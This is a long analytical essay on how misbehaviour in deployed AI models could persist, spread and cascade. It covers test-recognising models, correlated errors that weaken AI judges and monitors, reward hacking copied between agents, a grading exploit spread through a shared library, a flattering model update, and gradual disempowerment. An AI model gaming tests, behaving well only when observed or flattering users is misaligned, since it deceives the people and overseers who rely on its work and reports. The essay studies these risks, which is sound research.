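A model may also misbehave in particular situations rather than by chance. Johnson and Huo found that GPT-2 could give a good or bad answer to the same question about vaccines, depending on what they had asked it earlier about the shape of the Earth. More worryingly, a model might behave well whenever it recognises a test, so its record would alternate between good and bad behaviour as it moved between tests and real work.

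Repeating each prompt from a fresh start helps show whether bad answers arise from chance or context. Suppose researchers give a model 100 prompts, 20 times each, and get 100 bad answers in total. If every answer has a 5% chance of being bad, about 36 prompts will produce no bad answers, and almost none will produce more than five. If the cause is context, five prompts might produce bad answers every time while the other 95 produce none.

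| Cause of the alternation | Same prompt, repeated from a fresh start | Same prompt after a good history and a bad one |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Similar rate of bad answers for every prompt | No difference |
| Context | Some prompts nearly always bad, others nearly always good | Differs only while the triggering text remains |
| Two stable states | Depends on the state in which a fresh start leaves the model | Differs through many neutral turns, with occasional switches |

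If the model behaves well only when it recognises a test, repeating obvious test prompts will not reveal the misaligned behaviour, so some prompts have to look exactly like real work.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If particular situations trigger the bad behaviour, developers can look for the trigger and block it. If it occurs by chance, they can reduce the rate or add a check after each answer. Neither remedy would be enough if bad behaviour sustained itself once it began.

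### Records that could show flickering

Agents that work for days and keep notes are the most promising place to look for switching, because their notes can carry a state from one task to the next. Companies would need to record good runs as well as bad ones, including the date, the task, the model version, the sampling settings, the agent's starting text and notes, and whether anyone was monitoring it. They would also have to score behaviour at regular intervals with the same method.

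These records would show how long bad episodes last as well as how often they begin. Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance per turn of starting to behave badly and a 50% chance per turn of stopping once it has started. It behaves badly about 0.2% of the time, in episodes that last two turns on average. If those chances change to 1% and 5%, it behaves badly about 17% of the time, in episodes that average 20 turns. The longer episodes would be the more important warning, because they show that the agent has become less likely to return to good behaviour. If episodes became more frequent but stayed as short, chance or a change in the agent's tasks could explain the increase.

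Even one repeat of a serious incident could be informative. If the risk on each task were one in a million and independent of earlier tasks, the chance of the same agent misbehaving on two particular consecutive tasks would be one in a trillion. A repeat would therefore be strong evidence against independence, though both lapses could still have the same trigger.

Saved notes would also allow a direct experiment. When an agent misbehaves, researchers could start 20 copies from its current notes and 20 from notes saved before the misbehaviour, then give both groups the same series of ordinary tasks. If the first group kept misbehaving long after the original trigger had gone, while the second behaved well, that would be evidence of a second state. Researchers could then delete parts of the notes to find out which parts were sustaining the misbehaviour.

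## Similarity and connections among deployed models

One agent stuck in bad behaviour is a limited problem if other agents are different and work separately. The problem is much larger if thousands of copies of one model react to the same trigger, or if agents imitate what they read in one another's work.

### Why linked systems hold out and then fall together

*Anticipating Critical Transitions* (Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues, 2012) reviews research on networks whose parts, such as reefs or banks, can each be in one of two states and tend to match their neighbours. If the parts differ and have few links, they shift one by one as conditions worsen, and the network changes gradually. If they are similar and closely linked, healthy neighbours repair each local failure, so the network resists change for longer but eventually shifts all at once.

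A simple mathematical model shows both effects. Suppose each system fails when the pressure on it exceeds its own limit, and working systems reduce the pressure on the others, as hospitals might by lending staff. The pressure on each system is then a − c(1 − x), where a is the outside pressure, c is the strength of the help, and x is the share of systems that have failed.

| Limits of the systems | Help c | First failure at a = | Last failure at a = | All work again below a = |
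|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 50 to 70 | 0 | 50 | 70 | 50 |
| Spread evenly from 50 to 70 | 10 | 60 | 70 | 60 |
| Spread evenly from 50 to 70 | 30 | 80 | 80 | 70 |
| All 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| All 60 | 30 | 90 | 90 | 60 |

The gradual decline becomes a jump once the help that systems give one another exceeds the spread of the limits, which is 20 in the first three rows. Hysteresis appears at the same point because failed systems can no longer help one another recover.

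Repeated recovery can therefore be misleading evidence of resilience. Caribbean reefs recovered from one tropical storm after another, and people considered them highly resilient, but in the 1980s a sea urchin disease set off a large-scale collapse.

### The mathematics of shared failure

Similar systems can also fail together without any links, because they share the same weaknesses. Suppose N systems each fail with probability p, and the correlation between any two failures is r. The average share that fails is p whatever the value of r, but the variance of that share is

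p(1 − p)·[r + (1 − r)/N].

This comes from adding up N variances of p(1 − p) and N(N − 1) covariances of r·p(1 − p), then dividing by N². The same failures spread over independent systems would give the same variance with only N/(1 + (N − 1)r) of them. For N = 100 and p = 0.05:

| Correlation r | Standard deviation of the share failing | Equivalent number of independent systems |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2% | 100 |
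| 0.1 | 7.2% | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | 15.5% | 2.0 |
| 1 | 21.8% | 1 |

Adding systems can't reduce the variance below r·p(1 − p). Even copies of one model are not perfectly correlated, because they choose words partly at random. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.68 between the errors of copies. At that correlation, ten copies are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters.

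Pairwise correlations between systems do not determine how often all of them fail at once. For example, three systems might each fail half the time, with zero correlation between every pair. If they are fully independent, all three fail together one time in eight. But with the same failure rates and pairwise correlations, they could instead all fail together one time in four, or never.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found this gap in practice. All 67 models failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), while the pairwise correlations implied about 2.3%. Seventeen is a small number of problems, and a mistake in the answer key would also make every model look wrong. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for such mistakes in a numerical estimation task and found that they were not the main source of shared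 error there.

### How similar today's models are

Market concentration is the easiest measure of similarity to calculate, but it reflects how many companies sell AI and doesn't show whether their models behave alike. Correlated errors are more direct evidence of similar behavior. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random. On a second set, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

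One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Someone counting suppliers would treat the two models as independent. In Chen's tests of 15 newer models on a mix of subjects, the correlation between errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.46 across families, so using a model from a second company reduced it only slightly.

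Shared errors also limit the accuracy of voting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but voting did not reliably select the correct answer.

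Researchers have also compared models' answers to open questions, which have no single correct answer. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that these answers are strikingly similar, even across companies. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object to the study's use of answers to unrelated prompts as a baseline, because any two answers to the same prompt will have something in common. Some extra similarity remained under a stricter comparison, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real.

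Similarity in wording and structure may predict shared errors better than similarity in meaning. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) collected answers to 100 open prompts from 38 models and tested how well a file-compression program could shrink two models' answers together. Answers compress better together when they share patterns of wording and structure. Models whose answers shared fewer of these patterns also shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, although the association was modest. Differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared errors once the analysis accounted for these patterns.

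### Stronger models and shared mistakes

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even after accounting for their developer, design and size. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend across 130 models, comparing each only with models of similar accuracy from other developers. Their measure has to allow for chance, because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. It therefore uses

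κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

and also takes into account which wrong answers the models favour and how confident they are.

Those models are now old, and a more recent result seems to show the opposite. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026), a test of everyday reasoning, found that weaker models shared the most failures and that Claude Opus 4.7 was the least like the others. But it measured similarity as the number of questions both models failed divided by the number at least one failed. This doesn't adjust for chance, so weak models would look similar even if their errors were independent. Two independent models that each fail 80% of questions would score 67%, and two that each fail 10% would score 5%.

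*Three Ceilings* (2026) assumes that progress removes errors unique to one model faster than errors that models share. This would explain the trend, and it means that higher correlation does not imply more shared failures. Two models that each err 20% of the time with a correlation of 0.3 are both wrong on 8.8% of questions. If better models err 2% of the time with a correlation of 0.6, both are wrong on 1.2%.

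### When one model checks another

Those better models would be safer overall but worse at checking each other. The chance that a checker repeats a given error is p + r(1 − p), which rises from 44% to 61% in the example, so the checker catches a smaller share of the errors the models still make.

People who can't see the correct answers may not notice when an AI judge favors models similar to itself. Goel and colleagues had one of Alibaba's Qwen models grade other models without an answer key. It marked a smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and Meta's Llama model as 67% correct, but on a multiple-choice version of the test, the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. All nine AI judges in the study gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy.

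Adding judges helps less than it seems to. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, combined nine models from seven families to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones, and at that correlation no number of judges could be worth more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent judges would have been expected to miss fewer than one together. (An "error" here means disagreeing with most of 100 people, and some of the sentences are ambiguous.)

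Choosing a checker from another company is the usual remedy. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested it on 15 models. If two checkers each accept a share p of false claims, both accept a share

p² + r·p(1 − p).

If two models are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both are wrong 9.8% of the time. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%, while reducing each model's error rate to 15% at the original correlation lowers it to 6.8%. In the study, accuracy mattered more than model family. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation by the same 0.10, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% with one way of reading the models' internal activity, and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

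Gorbett and colleagues also offer a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key. They ask two models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72." If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. The method misses cases in which both models accept the wrong claim and reject the right one, so it gives only a minimum count of shared errors.

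### Cheating that spreads between agents

Connections add a second way for models to fail together, because agents can copy one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems that each had one faulty test. The agents could pass that test only by cheating, which their instructions forbade.

In the largest experiment, Vaid built networks of 256 agents, all running the same OpenAI model. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 never did. On the first problem, the share of unplanted agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% within three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

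That comparison does not prove copying, because neighbours also faced the same difficulty. In a separate test, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail and nobody cheat. Better evidence comes from experiments in which Vaid changed only what agents saw. Showing agents one cheat marked as accepted raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% in the model used for the networks, and from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1.

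Cheating did not always spread. On a second problem, no agent in the networks cheated. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached 12% instead of 30%. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials. Mixing it with models that copy cheats more readily might slow the spread, as Scheffer and colleagues' argument implies, but nobody has tested such a network.

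Cheating spread somewhat further through random links than through links within tight clusters (34% against 26%), though the experiment was too small to establish the difference. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes a Google DeepMind simulation of more realistic work, in which 100 agents had correctly solved 37 of 71 mathematical problems when one found a flaw in the grading system. Within 27 minutes, the exploit had spread through their shared library and the agents had used it to get the other 34 marked as solved.

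### Predicting a group from one agent

One advantage of identical agents is that measurements of a single agent may predict what the group will do. *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (Fukushima, 2026) studied groups of 32 copies of a small model debating whether a claim about climate was true. In each round, every agent read messages from some of the others and chose a side.

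Fukushima first questioned single agents to measure how an agent leans before it reads anything and how far each message moves it. A formula F(x) uses these measurements to give the share of agents expected to be right in the next round if a share x is right now. The group can settle at a share where F(x) = x. If two of these solutions are stable, the unstable one between them is the tipping point, and only groups that start above it should end up right.

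With the model Qwen3 8B, Fukushima correctly predicted in 15 of 16 conditions whether a group had one stable outcome or two. In the 11 conditions where two appeared, the predicted tipping point differed from the observed one by 0.04 on average. Fukushima made the final calculations after the group runs, but used only single-agent data collected before them.

Fukushima's earlier prediction for Llama 3.1 8B, recorded in advance, was that groups would escape a wrong consensus if agents read fewer than about 6.4 of the other 31 agents' messages. The prediction failed, and even groups that started 75% right ended up right in only 28–45% of runs. Each message had the measured effect, but the agents' initial lean depended on the claim's wording, and the claims used for calibration gave too favourable an estimate of that lean. The model tended to affirm whatever a claim asserted, so rewording a false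 claim as a denial reversed the group's verdict.

The method finds a threshold without waiting for recovery to slow, which would be valuable for AI systems that change too quickly to produce long records. But so far it has worked only for small models answering one yes-or-no question, and it requires measuring the agents beforehand on the same question they will face. In a group of different models, each would need its own measurements.

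### One patch for every copy

The strongest argument for similarity is that one patch can repair every copy of a model at once. A hundred hospitals that use the same model need only one investigation and one fix, whereas a flaw in a model that only one hospital uses may go unnoticed for months, and few hospitals could afford the experts to find it. Concentrating on one model might also lower p, because its developer can spend more on testing. Another drawback of variety is that more varied AI output could make people less inclined to give AI up.

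How much similarity matters depends on how harm grows with the number of failures. If harm is proportional to the share of systems that fail, correlation doesn't change the expected harm. If harm grows with the square of that share, because each additional failure leaves fewer places to turn for help, raising r from 0 to 0.5 in the example of 100 systems makes the expected harm about nine times as large. A shared patch would have to prevent or shorten most failures to offset that increase.

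A patch also works only if someone notices the fault and the patch arrives before the damage becomes permanent. Checkers that share the fault may miss it. An update can spread a new fault as easily as a repair, as happened with OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o. When agents have copied behaviour from a shared record, correcting the record may not be enough. In Vaid's experiments, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a cheat reduced copying only from 96% to 68%.

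The argument that one patch can fix every copy is good for obvious, reversible faults such as a crash, but weak for a subtle error of judgment that every copy and every checker shares.

### A condition that decides how sharp a shift would be

Similarity doesn't work as a state variable because no known process returns it to a usual level when models become more alike. It is closer to a second control parameter. In the table of linked systems, changing the spread of limits or the strength of help turned a gradual decline into a jump, but neither measures the outside pressure. Scheffer and colleagues likewise say that such structural features can't yet be used to tell how close a particular system is to a transition.

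Similarity therefore affects how useful other warning signs are, though it isn't a warning sign itself. In the varied, unlinked systems, the first failure came at a pressure of 50 and the last at 70, so people would have seen failures accumulate and had time to respond. The identical, linked systems all worked until the pressure reached 90. Operators of such systems could get some warning by running a few copies on low-stakes work without help from the rest. In the model, those copies would fail at 60.

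## How one failing variable could push the next past its threshold

Variables that depend on one another can fail together, as similar AI systems can. When a shift in one variable pushes another past its own threshold, the result is called a tipping cascade. Most of the mathematics comes from climate science, where the links between variables are physical. For example, if the Greenland ice sheet collapses, its meltwater could weaken the Atlantic's overturning circulation. *Emergence of cascading dynamics in interacting tipping elements of ecology and climate* (Klose, Karle and colleagues, 2019) gives another example, a chain of lakes joined by streams. When nutrients turn the first lake murky, the others may turn murky too, even though none of them has reached its own critical nutrient level.

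### Two linked systems

Take the equation that described sudden jumps during training, now with c as its control parameter:

dx/dt = −x³ + x + c.

Here a higher x is worse. With c = 0, the normal state is at x = −1 and the failed state is at x = 1. As before, the normal state vanishes when c rises to about 0.385, and the failed state vanishes when c falls to about −0.385.

Klose, Wunderling and colleagues (2021), in *What do we mean, 'tipping cascade'?*, link two such systems by adding a term to each one's control parameter that depends on the state of the other. With a link in one direction only, the equations are

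dx₁/dt = −x₁³ + x₁ + c₁

dx₂/dt = −x₂³ + x₂ + c₂ + d·(x₁ + 1)/2,

where d is the strength of the link. The extra term is zero while the first system rests at −1.

Suppose c₂ stays at 0.2, so the second system needs a further push of 0.185 to tip. As c₁ slowly rises to 0.385, x₁ increases from −1 to −0.58 and then jumps to 1.15. The extra term is then 1.08·d, so the second system tips if d exceeds about 0.17.

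If the link is slightly weaker, with d = 0.15, the second system doesn't tip when the first one does. It tips only if c₁ keeps rising to about 1.7, which people can prevent by holding c₁ where it is. Klose and colleagues call this a two phase cascade. With d = 0.2, the second system tips without any further rise in c₁, which is a domino cascade. If the second system starts very close to its own threshold, both tip almost together in a joint cascade.

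People may be able to stop a domino cascade after it has begun if they can act directly on the second system. Klose and colleagues think they could hardly do so, which is true if people can act only on c₁. With d = 0.2, the second system moves slowly past the place where its normal state used to be, so cutting c₂ from 0.2 to 0.15 within about seven time units of the first system's jump would still keep it from tipping. That is about nine times the second system's original return time.

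Repairing the first system afterwards does not repair the second, because the second system's failed state still exists after the extra term returns to zero. In the 2019 version of the model, Klose and colleagues let a healthy first system pull the second back towards normal. Even then, with c₂ at 0.2, the link has to be stronger than about 0.59 for recovery to spread, compared with 0.16 for collapse.

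### The proposed AI loop, link by link

The variables in AI oversight could form a loop. More AI output overloads reviewers, and people get less practice at doing the work themselves. Fewer people can then review the AI's work, so society depends more on AI and would lose more by withdrawing it. Organisations therefore keep the AI running and give it more to do, which increases its output further.

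| Link | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More output overloads reviewers | Partly measured | Reviewers on GitHub commented less on agents' code over time, but the share of it that nobody reviewed fell |
| Overloaded reviewers practise less | Assumed | None of the studies described here followed overloaded reviewers to find out |
| With less practice, fewer people can review | Partly measured | Students who let AI do their homework learned less, but no experiment tested whether they became worse at catching AI's mistakes |
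| With fewer able people, withdrawal costs more | Modelled | In the index of dependence, a lack of substitutes explained most of the gap between two hypothetical hospitals |
| When withdrawal costs more, AI use grows | Modelled | Simulated populations kept using AI after its benefit had fallen |

The second link is the weakest, because overloaded reviewers might get more practice at reviewing. The link holds only if people respond by letting AI do the checking, or if checking work teaches them less than doing the work themselves.

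*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) suggests that practice could decline without any overload. If firms and workers expect AI to take over a task, they have less reason to invest in learning it, which makes the takeover more likely. This argument is plausible, but the paper does not measure the effect.

The measurements also come from different groups, Chinese students for learning and programmers for review. The loop can exist only if all five links operate in the same organisation or society.

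### A test for runaway

Abrams, Pereira and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems*, describe the strength of a feedback loop by its gain g, which is how much of a small change remains after one lap:

Δx(t + 1) = g · Δx(t).

The change dies out if g is below 1 and grows if g is above 1. For a loop with several links, g is the product of their strengths. A link's strength here is the percentage change in one variable that follows from a 1% change in the variable before it.

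Suppose the five links have strengths of 0.9, 0.8, 1, 0.5 and 1, which multiply to g = 0.36. If a new product permanently adds 1% to AI output, the first lap adds another 0.36%, the second 0.13%, and so on. The total approaches 1/(1 − g) percent, or about 1.6%. The last column of the table assumes each lap takes a year.

| Gain g | Final effect of a lasting 1% push | Share of a one-off shock left after five laps | Return time |
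|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1 year |
| 0.7 | 3.3% | 17% | 2.8 years |
| 0.9 | 10% | 59% | 9.5 years |
| 1 | No limit | 100% | Never |

This is critical slowing down again, but it isn't useful here because a loop that includes training and hiring is too slow. Once g reached 0.9, researchers would need decades of data to measure the recovery.

Estimating g from its links is also difficult because their errors multiply. If each of five strengths is independently uncertain by a factor of 1.2 in either direction, an estimate of 0.7 for g is consistent with true values from about 0.47 to 1.05. The loop might therefore less than double a small push, or amplify it without limit. The uncertainty is far larger for links that nobody has measured.

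The product is more useful for choosing where to intervene. Halving the strength of any one link halves g, so an organisation doesn't have to fix the whole loop. For example, it could weaken the second link by requiring people to practise without AI even when they are busy.

Growth may not continue forever even when the gain is above 1, because the strengths of the links change as the variables do. A link stops working once the ability it erodes is gone, such as when nobody in a department can review unaided. A gain below 1 can still do serious harm, because a tenfold amplification of a large push could exceed what an institution can absorb.

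### Accumulating harms and gradual disempowerment

Two well-known accounts describe how people could lose control through linked changes like these rather than in a single takeover. The first, *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024), contrasts "decisive" risks, such as a superintelligent system suddenly destroying humanity, with "accumulative" ones. On the accumulative hypothesis, AI causes many smaller harms, including manipulation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and lost jobs. Society can survive each of them, but together they weaken the economy, political institutions and people's trust in one another. A modest shock could then set off failures that spread between these systems and end in irreversible collapse.

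In the picture of a ball in a valley, the valley narrows until an ordinary push can knock the ball out. Kasirzadeh uses this account to argue that the everyday harms of AI and existential risk are not separate subjects. But the paper leaves the critical thresholds for others to work out, so it cannot yet be used to judge how close society is to one.

Kulveit and colleagues, whose account requires no final shock, argue that economies, cultures and states serve people largely because they depend on people. In the United States, labour has received about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, fight and run offices, and soldiers and officials can refuse orders.

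If AI takes over these roles, that dependence ends, and so does much of the pressure to give people what they want. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which need their taxpayers less and can more easily ignore them. Culture could similarly drift away from what people want if AI replaces them as artists and companions. All of this could happen without an AI system seizing power, even if each system did what its designers intended.

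Kulveit and colleagues also explain why one part of society may fail to correct another. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend those profits to influence laws and public opinion. Some remedies only move the problem. For example, if a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people keep their living standards but come to depend on a government that no longer needs their taxes. The economy could grow throughout, which fits Kokotajlo's warning about relying on GDP.

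*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) reduces the economic part to a sequence in which AI becomes capable, its use spreads, people lose their jobs, and they can no longer afford to live. That sequence is easier to check against data than the full account. It is also much simpler and has no feedback loop, so it could happen without a tipping point.

It is unclear whether gradual disempowerment involves a tipping point. Abrams and colleagues require a tipping point to have self-reinforcing feedback, a threshold, and change that persists after the threshold is crossed. Kulveit and colleagues argue for the feedback and the persistence but don't identify a threshold, and human influence might decline smoothly.

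Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, proposes a threshold, the point at which people get worse results by making their own decisions than by leaving them to AI. Krook assumes that the AI acts in people's best interests, like a legal guardian, and argues that they would still lose their autonomy and decision-making skills. Krook's proposal has the same weakness as Krakauer's argument about the choice of goals, since people often have reasons besides better results to keep making a decision themselves.

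### How critics have replied

The most detailed reply, *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), criticises both accounts for including only feedback that makes the risk worse. Jedlička argues that people rarely accept disruptive technology passively. English textile workers destroyed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers did the same in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 for rules on AI. Fear of advanced AI could cause a political upheaval that changes how AI develops before the technology reaches any threshold. Jedlička calls this a social singularity.

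This is a gap in both accounts, though Jedlička overstates it for Kulveit and colleagues, who consider whether states, markets and culture could keep one another in check and give reasons why the checks might fail. The historical examples show that resistance is likely but don't show that it succeeds, and Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of the machine-breaking were often short-lived.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a response to Kulveit and colleagues, makes three other objections. It puts their scenario at about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It argues that handing decisions to aligned AI could be very good, because people are often selfish, closed-minded or incompetent. It also asks why people couldn't deal with the problems as they appear.

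The likelihood is a guess, but the other two objections have some merit. If AI really is aligned, refusing its help could be a serious mistake. But people would need to establish that it was aligned before handing over to it, which requires the review capacity and unaided skill that the loop erodes. Dealing with problems as they appear also becomes harder if dependence makes each correction more disruptive, so that objection is strongest early on, while people can still switch systems off without serious disruption.

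A member of Kulveit's team suggested in an online discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that people might still fail to act together even if everyone had a fully aligned AI representative. For example, several small states in an arms race might each have a brilliant AI diplomat, but the diplomats could compete to make binding threats instead of agreeing to disarm. The commenter was not certain of this, and thought it depended on whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together.

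### What pushes back

A balancing force subtracts from the gain. If the reinforcing links have a gain of 1.1 and opposition cancels 0.3 of any change in each lap, the net gain is 0.8, so a lasting 1% push levels off at 5% instead of growing without limit. But if the opposition responds to conditions from five laps earlier, it keeps overcorrecting and the swings grow, as they can when a drone's controller responds late.

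Public opposition could be a strong balancing force because it can work through elections, strikes and consumer choice. Jedlička adds that many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, which may help them organise. Countries also differ in their laws and institutions, so they are unlikely to follow one path. If a few ran into trouble first, the rest could learn from it. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that countries that keep people in charge may fall behind those that don't.

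Regulation after incidents works best when the harm is visible. It is therefore more promising in Kasirzadeh's scenario, where each of many small disasters could lead to new rules, than in gradual disempowerment, where public services might improve while people lose influence. Governments can sometimes act within days. The US order that led Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 came three days after the model's release.

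Liability has a similar limit. If a hospital has to pay when its AI misreads a scan, it has a reason to keep enough radiologists to check the scans. But a patient can sue over a particular mistake much more easily than over a slow fall in the number of doctors who could have caught it.

AI that helps with oversight weakens the first link by letting reviewers handle more output, but it may strengthen the second by leaving them less to do themselves. If it cut the first from 0.9 to 0.45 and raised the second from 0.8 to 1, the gain in the earlier example would still fall from 0.36 to about 0.23. This assumes that the AI reviewers catch the errors that matter, which is doubtful if they make the same mistakes as the systems they check.

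The best evidence of an active balancing force is still that software projects resisted unchecked AI-written code. Nobody knows whether hospitals or governments would respond as quickly.

Balancing forces can also weaken as the loop advances. Kulveit and colleagues point out that strikes lose their power when AI can do the strikers' work, and that AI surveillance could help governments stop protests before they start. If the opposition in the earlier example fell from 0.3 to 0.05, the net gain would be 1.05 and the loop would run away. Jedlička also warns that a government might emerge stronger from suppressing an uprising, and that societies' past success in correcting themselves doesn't guarantee they will do so in the case of AI.

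### Whether the next variable gives any warning

In the domino cascade above, with d = 0.2, someone who monitored only the second system would see little warning before the first one jumped. As c₁ rises from 0 to its threshold, the first system's recovery rate falls from 2 to 0, but the second's falls only from 1.32 to 1.14. Klose and colleagues likewise found that in a domino cascade the usual warning signs increased in the first system and stayed flat in the second.

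A two-phase cascade leaves more time. With d = 0.15, the second system's recovery rate drops from 1.19 to 0.43 when the first system tips, and the second system then stays in its weakened state. That drop should be visible, but Klose and colleagues caution that no particular size of drop shows a second collapse will follow. A smaller drop can occur even if the second system never tips.

The amount of warning also depends on how one system affects the next. In *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades*, Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025) simulated a slow system that influenced a faster one, and tried to predict whether the faster one would tip within a given time. When the influence was continuous, the forecasts were better than chance but worse than those for the slow system. When the slow system influenced the faster one only while collapsing, as when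 meltwater peaks during the loss of an ice sheet, the forecasts were no better than chance until that collapse was under way.

Reviewer skill and the review backlog could form a pair of slow and fast variables, because skill changes over months or years and a backlog over days or weeks. If a department slowly lost its skilled reviewers, its backlog could grow out of control while it was still losing them. Backlog records from earlier years would have shown little sign that this was coming.

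A link in the other direction is less dangerous, because there is more time to rescue a slow system after it passes its threshold. Ritchie, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025) explain in *The role of coupling and timescales for interacting tipping elements* that the largest safe overshoot is roughly inversely proportional to the square of its duration, so an overshoot half as long could safely go about four times as far past the threshold. A hospital could probably get through a hectic month without lasting loss of skill, but perhaps not three hectic years.

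Since the second variable may give little or no warning, it is safer to monitor the one likely to fail first and measure how strongly it affects the second.

An organisation could measure the loop's second link directly by giving some randomly chosen review teams 20% more AI output to review for three months, leaving the other teams' workload alone, and recording how many hours each team spends working without AI. If the busier teams practised less, that would be the first evidence for the link, and the size of the difference would indicate its strength.
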